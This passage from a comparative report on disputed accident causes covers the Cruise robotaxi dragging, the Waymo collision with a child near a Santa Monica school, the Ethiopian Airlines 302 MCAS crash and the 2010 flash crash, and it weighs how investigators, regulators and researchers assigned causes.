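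Koopman accepts this sequence but thinks there was a deeper cause than the misread impact and the bad map. The car tracked a pedestrian until another vehicle hit her a few feet away, then lost track of her and hit something it presumed to be a person. Its software did not infer from this that she might be under the car. One of its cameras showed her lower legs throughout the dragging, and the software briefly detected them without recognising what they were. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault, and Koopman takes this as a warning that a system can work as designed and still be unsafe because its designers left something out.

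The proposed remedies also differ. Cruise told NHTSA in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) that an update to its collision detection would have kept the car stationary, and left the field for the cause of the defect blank. Koopman (2024) proposed in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that a car should not move after injuring someone until a person had checked the scene or responded remotely very quickly. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car had started moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped. A rule requiring it to wait would have prevented the dragging, regardless of the sensor and map errors.

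Koopman therefore includes management decisions among the causes. He argues that Cruise took human safety operators out of its cars too early, and suggests that criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged it to make them pull over so quickly. Quinn Emanuel also blamed poor leadership, but for how Cruise dealt with regulators afterwards. Neither commissioned report reviewed Cruise's wider safety practices.

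### What the regulators decided

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October 2023. It found that the pullover had "increased the risk of, and may have caused" further injury (California DMV, 2023), but did not criticise the driving before the impact. It also suspended the permits because Cruise had failed to disclose the pullover, which made it harder for the department to judge whether the cars were safe.

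The DMV said that the video Cruise played on 3 October ended when the car first stopped, but Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had played the full video or tried to, and that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. The firm interviewed no officials, however, and could not establish from computer records which version Cruise had shown. More than 100 Cruise employees already knew about the dragging, and none mentioned it to the DMV at the meeting.

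The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, fined Cruise $112,500 for withholding information over 15 days (Claims Journal, 2024). *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (SFist, 2024) reports that the commission declined a request from the city's transport agency for an independent investigation and relied on the review that Cruise had paid for. Cruise also paid $500,000 to resolve a federal criminal case over what its managers left out when they briefed NHTSA (Lee, 2024, *Cruise pays fine, avoids criminal case for automated vehicle accident*).

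NHTSA came closest to addressing Koopman's question. Two weeks after the crash, it opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars were exercising appropriate caution around pedestrians. When it closed the case, NHTSA (2025) had data on 1,113 conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions, and noted that the cars had taken avoiding action in all five. It closed the case because the recall addressed what the cars did after a collision and Cruise had by then stopped operating. It made no finding on whether the robotaxi should have slowed for the crosswalk.

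### The child in Santa Monica

The same question arose after a collision at about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, near an elementary school in Santa Monica. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a nine-year-old girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and ran into the road from between her car and the large SUV in front. An empty Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 mph. The limit there was 25 mph, but the car was only about 40 feet beyond a 15 mph zone. It braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries.

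Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) stated that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also stated that, according to Waymo's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The announcement did not give the reaction time, starting speed or braking force used to calculate that figure.

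A model of this kind needs only a few numbers. If a driver travelling at speed *u* is a distance *d* from the child when she appears, takes a time *t* to react and then slows at a constant rate *a*, the speed at impact, *v*, is given by

v² = u² − 2a(d − ut).

If the right-hand side is negative, the car stops before it reaches her. The modeller takes *t* from studies of how people react. Exponent's report, for example, gave averages of 1.1 to 1.6 seconds for attentive drivers facing a hazard they expect. The modeller must also decide when *t* begins, which might be when the child's head shows above a bonnet or when she steps into the lane. The starting speed usually comes from the crash itself, to put a person in the same situation as the car.

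Waymo may have been generous to the human driver in its comparison, because the person it imagined seems to react quickly. If that person started at 17 mph and braked as hard as the car, at 0.7 g, then impact speeds of 14 mph for the person and 6 mph for the car imply that the person braked only about 0.3 seconds later than the car. If the car took half a second to react, the person took about 0.8 seconds, which is faster than Exponent's range. A slower person might not have braked at all before hitting her.

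### What a lower starting speed changes

The starting speed is easier to dispute, because a careful driver might already have been going slower than 17 mph at a school during drop-off, with cars queuing and children around.

A human driver who is going 17 mph, takes one second to react and brakes at 0.7 g would hit the child at 14 mph if she appeared about 29 feet away. The driver would cover 25 feet before braking and slow down over the remaining distance of a little over 4 feet. In the table, only the starting speed changes, while the distance, reaction time and braking stay the same.

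| Person's starting speed | Distance covered before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (the posted limit) | Over 29 feet | Hits her at 25 mph |
| 17 mph (the Waymo car's speed) | 25 feet | Hits her at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | 22 feet | Hits her at about 8 mph |
| 13 mph | 19 feet | Stops about 2 feet short |

A human driver travelling at 17 mph does much worse than Waymo's car, but one travelling at 13 mph does better, despite reacting more slowly. Assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds hardly changes this, because the driver would then avoid the child at any speed up to about 14.5 mph. The example leaves out the child's movement. Including it would probably favour the slower driver, because the child would have had more time to get out of the way.

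The same reasoning applies to Waymo's software, and here it requires no guesses about reactions or brakes. Braking distance grows with the square of speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes a distance proportional to 17² − 6² = 253, while stopping from 15 mph takes one proportional to 15² = 225. If the car had been going 15 mph when the child appeared at the same distance, and had reacted and braked in the same way, it would not have touched her. On Waymo's own figures, the car's speed was therefore a but-for cause of the collision, even if most people would have been driving at least as fast.

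Waymo's claim may well be right if the comparison is with an attentive person who had chosen the same speed. But it does not establish that 17 mph was a sensible speed for that street at that time, which is what NHTSA set out to examine. Five days after the collision, the agency opened an investigation into whether the car had exercised appropriate caution given the school, the hour and the young pedestrians (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). It also planned to examine how the software was meant to behave in and around school zones, including whether it kept to posted limits.

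The two federal agencies described the scene differently. NHTSA wrote that the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV and mentioned a crossing guard, other children and several more double-parked vehicles. The NTSB, which had video from the school as well as from the car, described a queue at a stop sign. The difference could matter to an investigator deciding what a careful driver should have expected, because passengers often get out of cars waiting outside a school.

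The NTSB's account is preliminary and gives no probable cause. Neither the NTSB nor NHTSA appears to have published a conclusion by early December 2026. NHTSA has asked Waymo how its cars determine the speed limit in a school zone, but the answer appears to be blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

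## Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, 2019: three national agencies and one control system

On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa for Nairobi, killing all 157 people on board. Agencies from Ethiopia, the United States and France worked on the investigation under the same international rules and with the same flight recorders. All three concluded that an automatic system called MCAS had pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading. Ethiopia's bureau named this as the only probable cause. The American and French agencies thought the pilots' handling of the aircraft had also contributed, and published their objections when the Ethiopian report left it out. The three agencies had the same job, whereas NHTSA and the NTSB had partly been answering different questions about Williston.

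### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX has heavier engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and Boeing found that they tended to pitch the nose up when it was already high. AVweb's *Faulty Design, Weak Pilot Training and Maintenance Lapses Caused 737 MAX Crash* explains that Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down automatically, so that the aircraft would feel like the older models. MCAS follows fixed rules and uses no machine learning.

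MCAS changes the aircraft's trim, the tilt of the horizontal tail surface (the stabiliser). In a well-trimmed aircraft, pilots do not have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. According to the final report of Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau, *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (EAIB, 2022), MCAS acted when the autopilot was off, the wing flaps were up and the angle of attack was above a threshold. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and a wing stalls if this angle gets too high. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS relied on one at a time.

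A pilot could stop or reverse MCAS with thumb switches that trim the aircraft electrically. If the angle-of-attack reading was still high five seconds after the pilot released them, MCAS started again. Pulling back on the column normally interrupts nose-down trim on a 737, but Boeing disabled that safeguard while MCAS was active. Pilots could also cut the power to the trim motor, but they then had to turn a wheel by hand to move the stabiliser.

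Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. After a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed in October 2018, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on handling unwanted nose-down trim, and regulators ordered airlines to pass the instructions on.

### From the false reading to the crash

The timeline below starts seconds after take-off, when the left sensor's reading went wrong. It comes from the Ethiopian report, except for the stabiliser's position after the second MCAS command, which is in SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. Lower stabiliser numbers mean more nose-down trim.

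| Minutes and seconds | Event | Stabiliser position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Left sensor starts to misread, soon showing 74.5° against about 15° on the right; stall warning begins | 5.6 |
| 0:39 | Autopilot engages at the captain's third attempt | 4.6 |
| 1:12 | Autopilot disconnects itself | 4.6 |
| 1:16 | First MCAS command, 9 seconds | 2.1 |
| 1:30 | Captain trims nose-up for 2 seconds | 2.3 |
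| 1:38 | Second MCAS command, 7 seconds | 0.4 |
| 1:44 | Captain trims nose-up for 9 seconds | 2.3 |
| 1:54 | Pilots cut power to the trim motor | 2.3 |
| 1:59 | Third MCAS command, with no effect | 2.3 |
| 2:37 | Speed passes the 340-knot limit; warning sounds | 2.3 |
| 3:05 | First officer tries the hand wheel and cannot move it | 2.3 |
| 4:27 | Pilots restore power; captain trims nose-up twice, briefly | 2.3 |
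| 4:37 | Fourth MCAS command, 5 seconds | 1.0 |
| 5:00 | Recordings stop | – |

The false reading caused problems before MCAS activated. The autopilot lowered the nose to gain speed the aircraft did not need. The autothrottle, which should have reduced engine power after take-off, left it at the take-off setting and gave no warning that it had failed. By the time the pilots cut power to the trim motor, the captain was pulling on the column with 80 pounds of force, and later with about 100.

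### Three accounts of the cause

Ethiopia's bureau found that the probable cause was repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS, triggered by the false reading, and called the MCAS activation system "unrecoverable". The ten contributing factors it listed all concern the design of MCAS or what Boeing failed to test, explain or teach. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reproduces these factors, along with much of the bureau's analysis and the NTSB's comments on a draft.

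In those comments the NTSB agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause, but it wanted to add the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and failure to manage engine power as a second probable cause. It also proposed as contributing factors that the airline had not prepared its crews to respond to unwanted trim as Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had instructed, and that a foreign object had damaged the sensor. At Tempe the NTSB had ranked the operator's inattention above the company's failings, but here it asked only that the crew's actions be ranked equally with MCAS.

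France's agency, the BEA, was most interested in the 76 seconds before MCAS first acted. In comments published with BEA's *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, it said that when the stall warning began, the pilots should have held the column firmly, disconnected the autopilot and autothrottle, and lowered the nose smoothly, all from memory. Of these steps, the captain only lowered the nose. He then tried three times to engage the autopilot, and nobody touched the throttles. The BEA also criticised the airline for sending out the MCAS instructions only through Logipad, a document system for pilots, which gave the airline no way to know whether the pilots had understood them.

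The Ethiopian bureau considered why the pilots acted as they did. It noted that they had trained for a stall warning with the autopilot already on and the autothrottle off, following Boeing's guidelines, and that Boeing's bulletin described a sensor fault that could occur "during manual flight only". The captain may have read this to mean that the fault would go away if he could engage the autopilot. That plausibly explains an otherwise puzzling choice, and the BEA's comments do not address it. But the bureau traced such reasons to Boeing's documents and hardly examined the airline's own training. Only one of its eight new recommendations is addressed to the airline, and it concerns following up questions put to a manufacturer.

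The agencies also disagreed about whether the pilots had been shown two warning messages. The false reading should have triggered messages on both pilots' displays, warning that the left and right instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. The flight recorder does not store these messages. Ethiopia's draft report said they never appeared. The NTSB and the BEA replied that simulator tests and Boeing's description of the system showed that they had. The pilots never mentioned the messages, which the BEA took as evidence that they had probably not noticed them. One passage in Ethiopia's final report says the messages may have appeared while the pilots were looking at a warning light elsewhere.

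The agencies also disagreed about the cockpit transcript. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reported the NTSB's complaint that the Ethiopian bureau had altered a transcript agreed by the whole international team, leaving out key statements about the crew's performance and inserting commentary. The BEA said the missing parts showed the first officer in difficulty. He had 361 total flying hours. Readers of the Ethiopian report therefore have less evidence about the crew's performance than the investigators had, and cannot judge the crew's part from the report alone.

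### What broke the sensor

Ethiopia's bureau concluded that a wiring fault dating from the aircraft's manufacture had probably cut power to the heater in the left sensor. It pointed to problems in the four months since delivery, including erratic altitude readings, rolling movements under autopilot, a fault in the auxiliary power unit and a dead power socket in the cockpit. It argued that a bird strike could explain none of these problems.

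The American and French agencies thought that something, most likely a bird, had broken the sensor's vane, the small fin that turns with the airflow. They relied mainly on work by Collins Aerospace, the sensor's manufacturer. Collins analysed possible failures and found that the flight data fit earlier cases in which birds had partly broken off a vane, and did not fit any internal fault. The BEA cited the company's wind tunnel tests and modelling and called an impact the only possible scenario.

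Collins had an interest in clearing its own product, and the Ethiopian bureau objected that it had not examined the wiring or how Boeing tested it. The objection is fair because a sound sensor can still send a bad signal through a faulty circuit. But the heater's failure is weak evidence for the bureau's theory. According to the BEA, an impact that broke the vane would also have broken the heater's wires, so the heater would have failed under either theory. The heater keeps ice off the vane, and the temperature at the airport was about 17°C. Losing heat would not obviously explain why the reading jumped to 74.5 degrees in three-quarters of a second.

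The bureau also had investigators walk the runway and its edges, where they found no trace of a bird or a vane. The NTSB replied that they had searched eight days after the crash and had not covered the area around taxiway D, where the aircraft was when the reading went wrong. The bureau wrote that the search started near taxiway C and extended "toward" D. It also wrote that staff stationed by the runway immediately remove dead animals, which makes the lack of remains eight days later even less informative, although those staff reported finding no bird. The bureau had found a bird hazard at the airport after an eagle damaged the engine of a Boeing 767 in November 2018.

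The bird strike explanation is therefore much better supported, though nobody has found the bird or the vane. The answer affects whether prevention should focus on controlling birds or improving wiring, but it matters much less for judging MCAS. Sensors on the outside of an aircraft will sometimes break, and the aircraft should be able to survive that whatever the cause.

### Was the aircraft recoverable?

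The NTSB said that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures, while the Ethiopian bureau said that they could not exert the force needed. Each claim is most convincing for a different part of the flight.

The evidence about what happened after the pilots cut the power to the trim motor favours the Ethiopian account. The stabiliser was about 2.7 units out of trim. One unit takes 15 turns of the hand wheel, so the first officer would have had to turn it about 40 times. Boeing calculated that the wheel needed a force of 42 to 53 pounds, according to Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis*. The captain needed both hands to keep the nose up and kept asking the first officer to pull with him. Boeing's test rig could reproduce an error of only 1.5 units at that speed. Investigators tried to land in a simulator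 with the accident's trim and failed. John Lauber, a former NTSB member who criticised the Ethiopian report for ignoring the crew's part, told the Seattle Times that the crew were "doomed from that point on", according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023).

Lauber blamed excessive speed for making the manual trim wheel so hard to turn. The Ethiopian bureau disagreed, because the wheel was also extremely hard to turn in tests at 220 knots. But those tests don't rule out that flight 302's extra 120 knots made a difference. The pilots could have kept the speed down by reducing power earlier, which is why the NTSB and the BEA both stress the throttles.

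For the period before the pilots cut the power, the evidence favours the NTSB. The captain's nine-second press on the thumb switches stopped the second MCAS command early and raised the stabiliser from 0.4 to 2.3 units, or about 0.21 units a second. At that rate, another 13 seconds would have removed the remaining 2.7 units of error, and the pilots could then have cut the power with the aircraft in trim. The Ethiopian bureau argued that MCAS denied the pilots control of the trim, but the recorded data show that the stabiliser moved nose-up whenever the captain pressed the switches.

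However, the captain would have had to know to hold the trim switches for about 22 seconds, when pilots usually press them for two or three. In the runaway stabiliser procedure that pilots practised, they cut power to the electric trim at once and used the trim wheel. Boeing's bulletin mentioned relieving the forces with electric trim first, but only in a note that, according to the Ethiopian bureau, did not match the checklist or the training. The captain was also dealing with a shaking control column, a voice warning him not to sink, and an airspeed display whose coloured bands suggested that he was dangerously slow while its number kept rising.

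Pilots in Boeing's engineering simulator said it felt instinctive to use as much electric trim as they needed, though they recognised that such long presses were unusual. They were trying to reproduce the accident and knew what was coming, so their reaction is weak evidence of how a surprised crew would respond. The aircraft was therefore "recoverable" if the crew diagnosed the false stall warning quickly, reduced power, and held the switches far longer than usual. The simulator sessions showed that this was physically possible, but not how many airline crews would have done it.

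### Designing for the pilots who will be there

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS command and correct it with the column, the trim switches and the existing checklist. It had not assessed how the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off would affect them. If many trained crews would make the same mistakes, the designer should have planned for those mistakes.

The NTSB had made this argument itself. In September 2019 it issued seven recommendations to the FAA, including that Boeing consider how all the possible cockpit alerts would affect pilots' responses. Ethiopia's bureau endorsed the recommendations in its interim report and repeated the one about alerts to Boeing in its final report. The NTSB held to this view in its comments on the draft, writing that protective design "must adequately account for expected human behavior to be successful".

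There was also evidence that Boeing could have foreseen the danger. Global News' *Boeing contemplated system redesign before fatal crashes* reports that, before either crash, Boeing engineers and test pilots had discussed how bad data from one sensor could trigger MCAS repeatedly, and had considered a redesign. The FAA's *737 RTS Summary* (2022) lists the reliance on a single sensor and the reset that let MCAS act repeatedly as the first two problems to fix before the MAX could fly again.

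The crew's handling still mattered. If the crew had reduced power and trimmed fully, the aircraft would probably have survived, so their handling passes the but-for test, as MCAS does. The BEA also had a practical reason for including it, as it thought a proper study of these pilots would yield lessons that went beyond MCAS. Redesigning MCAS does not help a crew that gets a false stall warning in another type of aircraft.

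Javier de Luis, an aerospace professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose sister died in the crash, told the Seattle Times that the competing accounts raised secondary causes "to the same level" as Boeing's design, and that people would remember that the pilots had not known what they were doing. The NTSB's proposed wording is open to that objection because it gave equal rank as causes to a design that regulators later ordered changed and to the errors of the two pilots in their last five minutes. The NTSB could have answered him by keeping MCAS as the probable cause and listing the crew's actions among the contributing factors, which is broadly what the BEA asked for.

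### Who had something to protect

Ethiopian Airlines is state-owned. The bureau investigating its crash answered to the transport ministry and named the airline and the country's aviation regulator as its technical advisers. The airline's parent group also runs the airport, so a finding of a bird strike would have reflected on the group too. But the airline was still buying the MAX. The day before the report came out, the US Export-Import Bank completed $281 million in loan guarantees for new MAX jets.

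The NTSB took part because a US company had designed and built the aircraft. Boeing, Collins and the FAA advised its team, and each had reason to prefer that the crash be explained by a bird strike and a mishandled emergency rather than by a bad design or a production fault. Jeff Guzzetti, a former investigator for both the FAA and the NTSB, accepted that the board is "somewhat compelled" to consider a US manufacturer's views, but thought it had based its conclusions on the evidence. He called the Ethiopian report "whitewashed".

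The BEA seems to have had the least at stake of the three agencies. Ethiopia had chosen the French agency to read the recorders so that the work would be independent of the American manufacturer, and France is also home to Airbus, Boeing's main rival. The BEA's agreement with the NTSB is therefore the best sign that the criticism of the crew was not simply a defence of Boeing. Their agreement about the sensor is weaker evidence, because both agencies depended on the tests by Collins.

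Boeing had already accepted sole liability in 2021, when it settled a civil lawsuit over the victims' deaths and declared that neither the pilots nor the airline was at fault. Because the declaration was a term of the settlement, it is weak evidence about what caused the crash.

### How the dissent became public

Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation sets the rules for air accident investigations, whose sole purpose is to prevent accidents. The country where the crash happened leads the investigation and sends a draft of its final report to the other participating states. If a state comments within 60 days, the lead country must amend the report or, if it disagrees with the comments, attach them at that state's request.

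The American and French agencies commented on drafts from January 2021 and later asked for their comments to be included in an appendix. Ethiopia's bureau published its report on 23 December 2022, but linked to different versions from the ones they had asked it to attach. The NTSB announced on 27 December that it had taken "the unusual step" of publishing its comments itself (NTSB, 2022), and France's BEA followed a week later. The NTSB published more comments on 24 January 2023 because the final report contained material it had not had a chance to review, including the finding about electrical faults (NTSB, 2023). Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, called this "unprecedented" in The Jakarta Post's *NTSB rebukes Ethiopia over Boeing 737 MAX report* (2023).

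Annex 13 gives other countries the right to have their disagreement printed, but no agency can overrule the one leading the investigation, so Ethiopia's finding of probable cause remains the official one. Ethiopia's report does not include the other agencies' final arguments, so readers have to compare documents from three websites to see where the agencies differ.

### The Indonesian report on the first crash

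Indonesian investigators had treated the Lion Air crash differently. That crash killed 189 people after another false reading set off MCAS. According to AVweb, the investigators described a chain of failures in the aircraft's design, the pilots' performance and training, and the airline's maintenance. They criticised Boeing for relying on one sensor and not telling pilots about MCAS, but also listed a miscalibrated sensor and the crew's trouble managing the emergency.

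The Lion Air pilots had never heard of MCAS, while the Ethiopian pilots had received Boeing's bulletin. The case for listing the crew's actions among the contributing factors was therefore stronger in the second accident, yet only the Indonesian report, on the first accident, listed them. Including them did not weaken its criticism of Boeing. Ethiopia's bureau also rejected the Indonesian explanation for the bad sensor and attributed both crashes to production defects.

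## The flash crash of 2010: many trading programs, several explanations

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged for about five minutes and then recovered most of the loss within half an hour. No economic news explained it. The crashes at Williston, Tempe and Addis Ababa each involved one automated system and a few people, but this one involved many trading programs that bought from and sold to one another, each reacting to what the others did. Investigators have blamed a very large automated sale, high-frequency traders, a London trader's fake orders, late price reports and a breakdown in the links between markets. Some of these explanations contradict each other, while others describe different parts of the crash.

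### The contract, the sale and the fast traders

The fall was steepest in the E-mini, a contract that is a bet on the future level of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares. Each contract is worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 that day. An investor who owns shares and fears a fall can sell E-minis, which make money for the seller if the index drops. CME Group, which runs the exchange, publishes the waiting orders to buy and sell (the order book) but not the traders' names.

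At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge the shares it held. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, identify the company as Waddell & Reed. Its program was set to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price.

High-frequency traders use programs that buy and sell within thousandths or millionths of a second, although US regulators have never formally defined the term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* (2016). They make a small profit per trade on a huge number of trades and seldom hold anything for long. In the three days before the crash, 16 high-frequency trading accounts did about a third of all E-mini trading.

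The sell program followed a fixed rule, as MCAS did, and none of these investigations attributes the crash to machine learning.

### The regulators' report and the exchange's reply

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, investigated the crash together. Neither agency had made or run a trading program, but both were responsible for the markets that had failed. They released preliminary findings on 18 May 2010 and a final report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Compliance Week reported that the preliminary findings included no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism.

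*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the final report's account at length. In that account, prices were already volatile and buyers were becoming scarce when the sale began. High-frequency traders and others bought the first contracts. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought E-minis and sold shares, which spread the selling to the stock market. By 2:45:28 the E-mini order book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. An automatic safeguard then paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards.

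Many individual shares kept falling. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices that differed by at least 60 per cent from those a few minutes earlier. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent at 2:49 and for $39.51 a minute later.

The report put the sell program at the start of these events but did not treat it as the only cause. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded that there was "no one culprit" (Chilton 2010, in *Crash Cart*).

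The exchange operator, CME Group (2010), replied the next day that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the 5.7 million traded that day, and that the seller accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. It added that more than half of the seller's contracts were sold while prices were rising. CME Group had reasons to defend both a customer's lawful trade and its own market, but the regulators' figures support its last point. The program sold about 35,000 contracts while prices fell, which left about 40,000 for the recovery.

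Share of volume is a poor measure of the effect of a trader who only sells. A fast trader who buys and resells the same contract ten times adds a lot to the volume but leaves no extra contracts for others to hold. Kirilenko and colleagues separated out traders who ended the day with a large position. Between 2:32 and the pause, the sellers in this group sold 33,944 more contracts than the buyers in it bought. The program sold 35,000 contracts, about the size of that gap.

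CME Group's figures are better evidence that the sale was not enough to cause a crash, since prices rose during more than half of it. An essay in Nautilus, *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, supports this by reporting that Waddell & Reed had made similar trades for decades. But the regulators found that this sale was the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position so far that year. Kyle and Obizhaeva list it with other large sales associated with market falls, including those by portfolio insurers in the 1987 crash. Their list makes it more plausible that a big, fast sale can bring down a market, but it leaves out the big sales that did no harm.

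### What the high-frequency traders did

The published version of the study by Kirilenko and colleagues is more cautious than the common summary of it, which is that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse. The study uses confidential records that CME supplies to the CFTC, covering every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with account identifiers. All four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. The regulators had drawn on an early version of the study for their own report, so the two are not independent.

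The researchers sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. They identified the high-frequency traders using only data from the three days before the crash, so that unusual behaviour on 6 May could not affect who was in the group. They then measured, second by second, how changes in these traders' holdings related to changes in price. The pattern was almost the same during the fall as on the earlier days, but slower intermediaries changed their behaviour.

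The high-frequency traders could not have absorbed the sale. Their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, and the price fell further. That was small compared with 35,000 but large for a market in which buy orders were about to drop below 1,050.

The traders may therefore have worsened the crash while trading as they usually did. Selling quickly to limit a position is harmless when many buyers are waiting, but can push the price down sharply when few are. The study does not prove that this happened, because traders respond to prices as well as influence them, and the researchers drew no causal conclusion from the pattern.

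### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, the US government announced criminal and civil cases against Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London. It accused him of "spoofing", which farmdoc daily (2015) defines as placing orders with no intention of carrying them out, to mislead others. A spoofer might place large sell orders slightly above the current price. Other traders see many sellers, expect a fall and lower their own prices. The spoofer cancels the orders before anyone can accept them, and profits from the price movement. Sarao allegedly made $40 million (Peterson 2015, *More on "Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?"*).

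The CFTC alleged that on the day of the crash Sarao's fake orders were worth from $170 million to more than $200 million, and for a time made up 20 to 29 per cent of all sell orders in the book. HuffPost's *Lessons From the "Flash Crash" Regulatory Fiasco* (2015) quotes a Reuters report in which the CFTC's head of enforcement, Aitan Goelman, said that Sarao was significantly responsible for an order imbalance that was "one of the conditions that led to the flash crash". Goelman was describing a contribution to market conditions, so his claim was compatible with the 2010 report's account of the sell program.

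The 2010 explanation did not rely on Sarao. Researchers could miss fake orders partly because such orders never become trades. Kirilenko and colleagues had records only of completed trades, so they could not see cancelled orders. CME Group (2015) responded to the case by saying that it and the regulators had already concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash. That was an odd summary, because the regulators' report began its account of the crash with a sale of futures.

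Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud. Neither offence requires proof of a market crash, so his plea does not settle whether he helped cause the 2010 crash.

### Could fake orders have moved the market that far?

Aldrich and colleagues tested the government's claim using all the orders at the ten best buying and ten best selling prices, timed to the millisecond. On 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011, they compared the balance of orders in each five-second period with the price change in the next. Sarao allegedly tended to add 2,400 contracts at the fourth to seventh best selling prices. The study's main estimate was that this many extra contracts lowered the price by 0.0135 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of one per cent), whereas the E-mini fell by about 500 basis points in the crash.

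The comparison slightly understates the government's case, because fake orders could stay in the book for much longer than five seconds. But even if orders for 2,400 contracts had stayed there for an hour, and their effect had built up in every five-second period, the total effect would have been about 10 basis points, or one-fiftieth of the fall.

An average over 34 days may also understate the effect in a stressed market. Aldrich and colleagues acknowledge that some programs might have withdrawn in response to the imbalance, and that nobody can now disprove this. But their data show that several days in late April and early May had similar imbalances and no crash. They conclude that Sarao was probably not a but-for cause. They also argue that even if he was, he could not have foreseen the result, which matters because US sentencing guidelines count only financial losses that were reasonably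 foreseeable.

The two sides disagree partly because they had different evidence. The government knew which orders were Sarao's. Aldrich and colleagues had bought anonymous data from CME, so they could estimate the effect of orders like his but could not trace who had responded to them.

### Broken links and late prices

Menkveld and Yueshen, in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, offer what they call "suggestive evidence" that arbitrage between markets broke down. Arbitrage lets a seller of E-minis in Chicago draw on buyers of shares in New York as well, so without it the seller has to rely on buyers in Chicago alone. Yueshen explains in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that the shares whose prices first differed between exchanges were also the first to crash.

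Using the large seller's own trading records, they estimate that the seller lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by trading at worse prices than it could have had elsewhere. Yueshen calls the seller a victim of the crash, but it could also have helped cause it. The breakdown began at about 2:44:27, when the E-mini had already been falling steeply for about two minutes, so it may have deepened that fall but did not start it.

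Aldrich and colleagues found that orders for shares kept responding to E-mini prices within thousandths of a second until the pause, which is evidence against a simple communications failure. They suggest that arbitrageurs had reached the limits on how many E-minis they could hold.

Aldrich and colleagues also found that, from 2:42:45, some trades made away from the main exchanges reached the public price feed late, so old, higher prices appeared among current ones. Price gaps of more than 50 cents appeared in a widely traded fund that tracks the S&P 500 in 878 quarter-second periods that day, and in no more than one on any other day they checked. Programs that saw these prices might have stopped trading for safety. But the late reports could equally have been a symptom of frantic trading, and the researchers did not decide between these explanations.

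The answer affects how much of the recovery to attribute to the five-second pause in trading. CME Group said the pause gave buyers time to return. According to Aldrich and colleagues, prices kept falling for about 15 seconds after trading restarted, and began to recover only when the late reports briefly stopped.

### Trigger, amplifier and fragility

An explanation of a crash may concern its trigger (the event that starts the fall), an amplifier (a process that makes the fall larger) or fragility (the market conditions that let a small shock cause a large fall).

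| Account | Main evidence | What it mainly explains |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators' 2010 report | Trades by account, with summaries of orders | The sell program as trigger, in a fragile market |
| CME Group | The exchange's own records | Why the sell program was not to blame |
| Kirilenko and colleagues | Every E-mini trade, by account | Possible amplification by fast traders |
| US case against Sarao | His orders and the order book | Fragility |
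| Aldrich and colleagues | Anonymous orders and price reports | The sell program and fragility; perhaps late prices |
| Menkveld and Yueshen | The seller's trades and prices across markets | Amplification by broken arbitrage |

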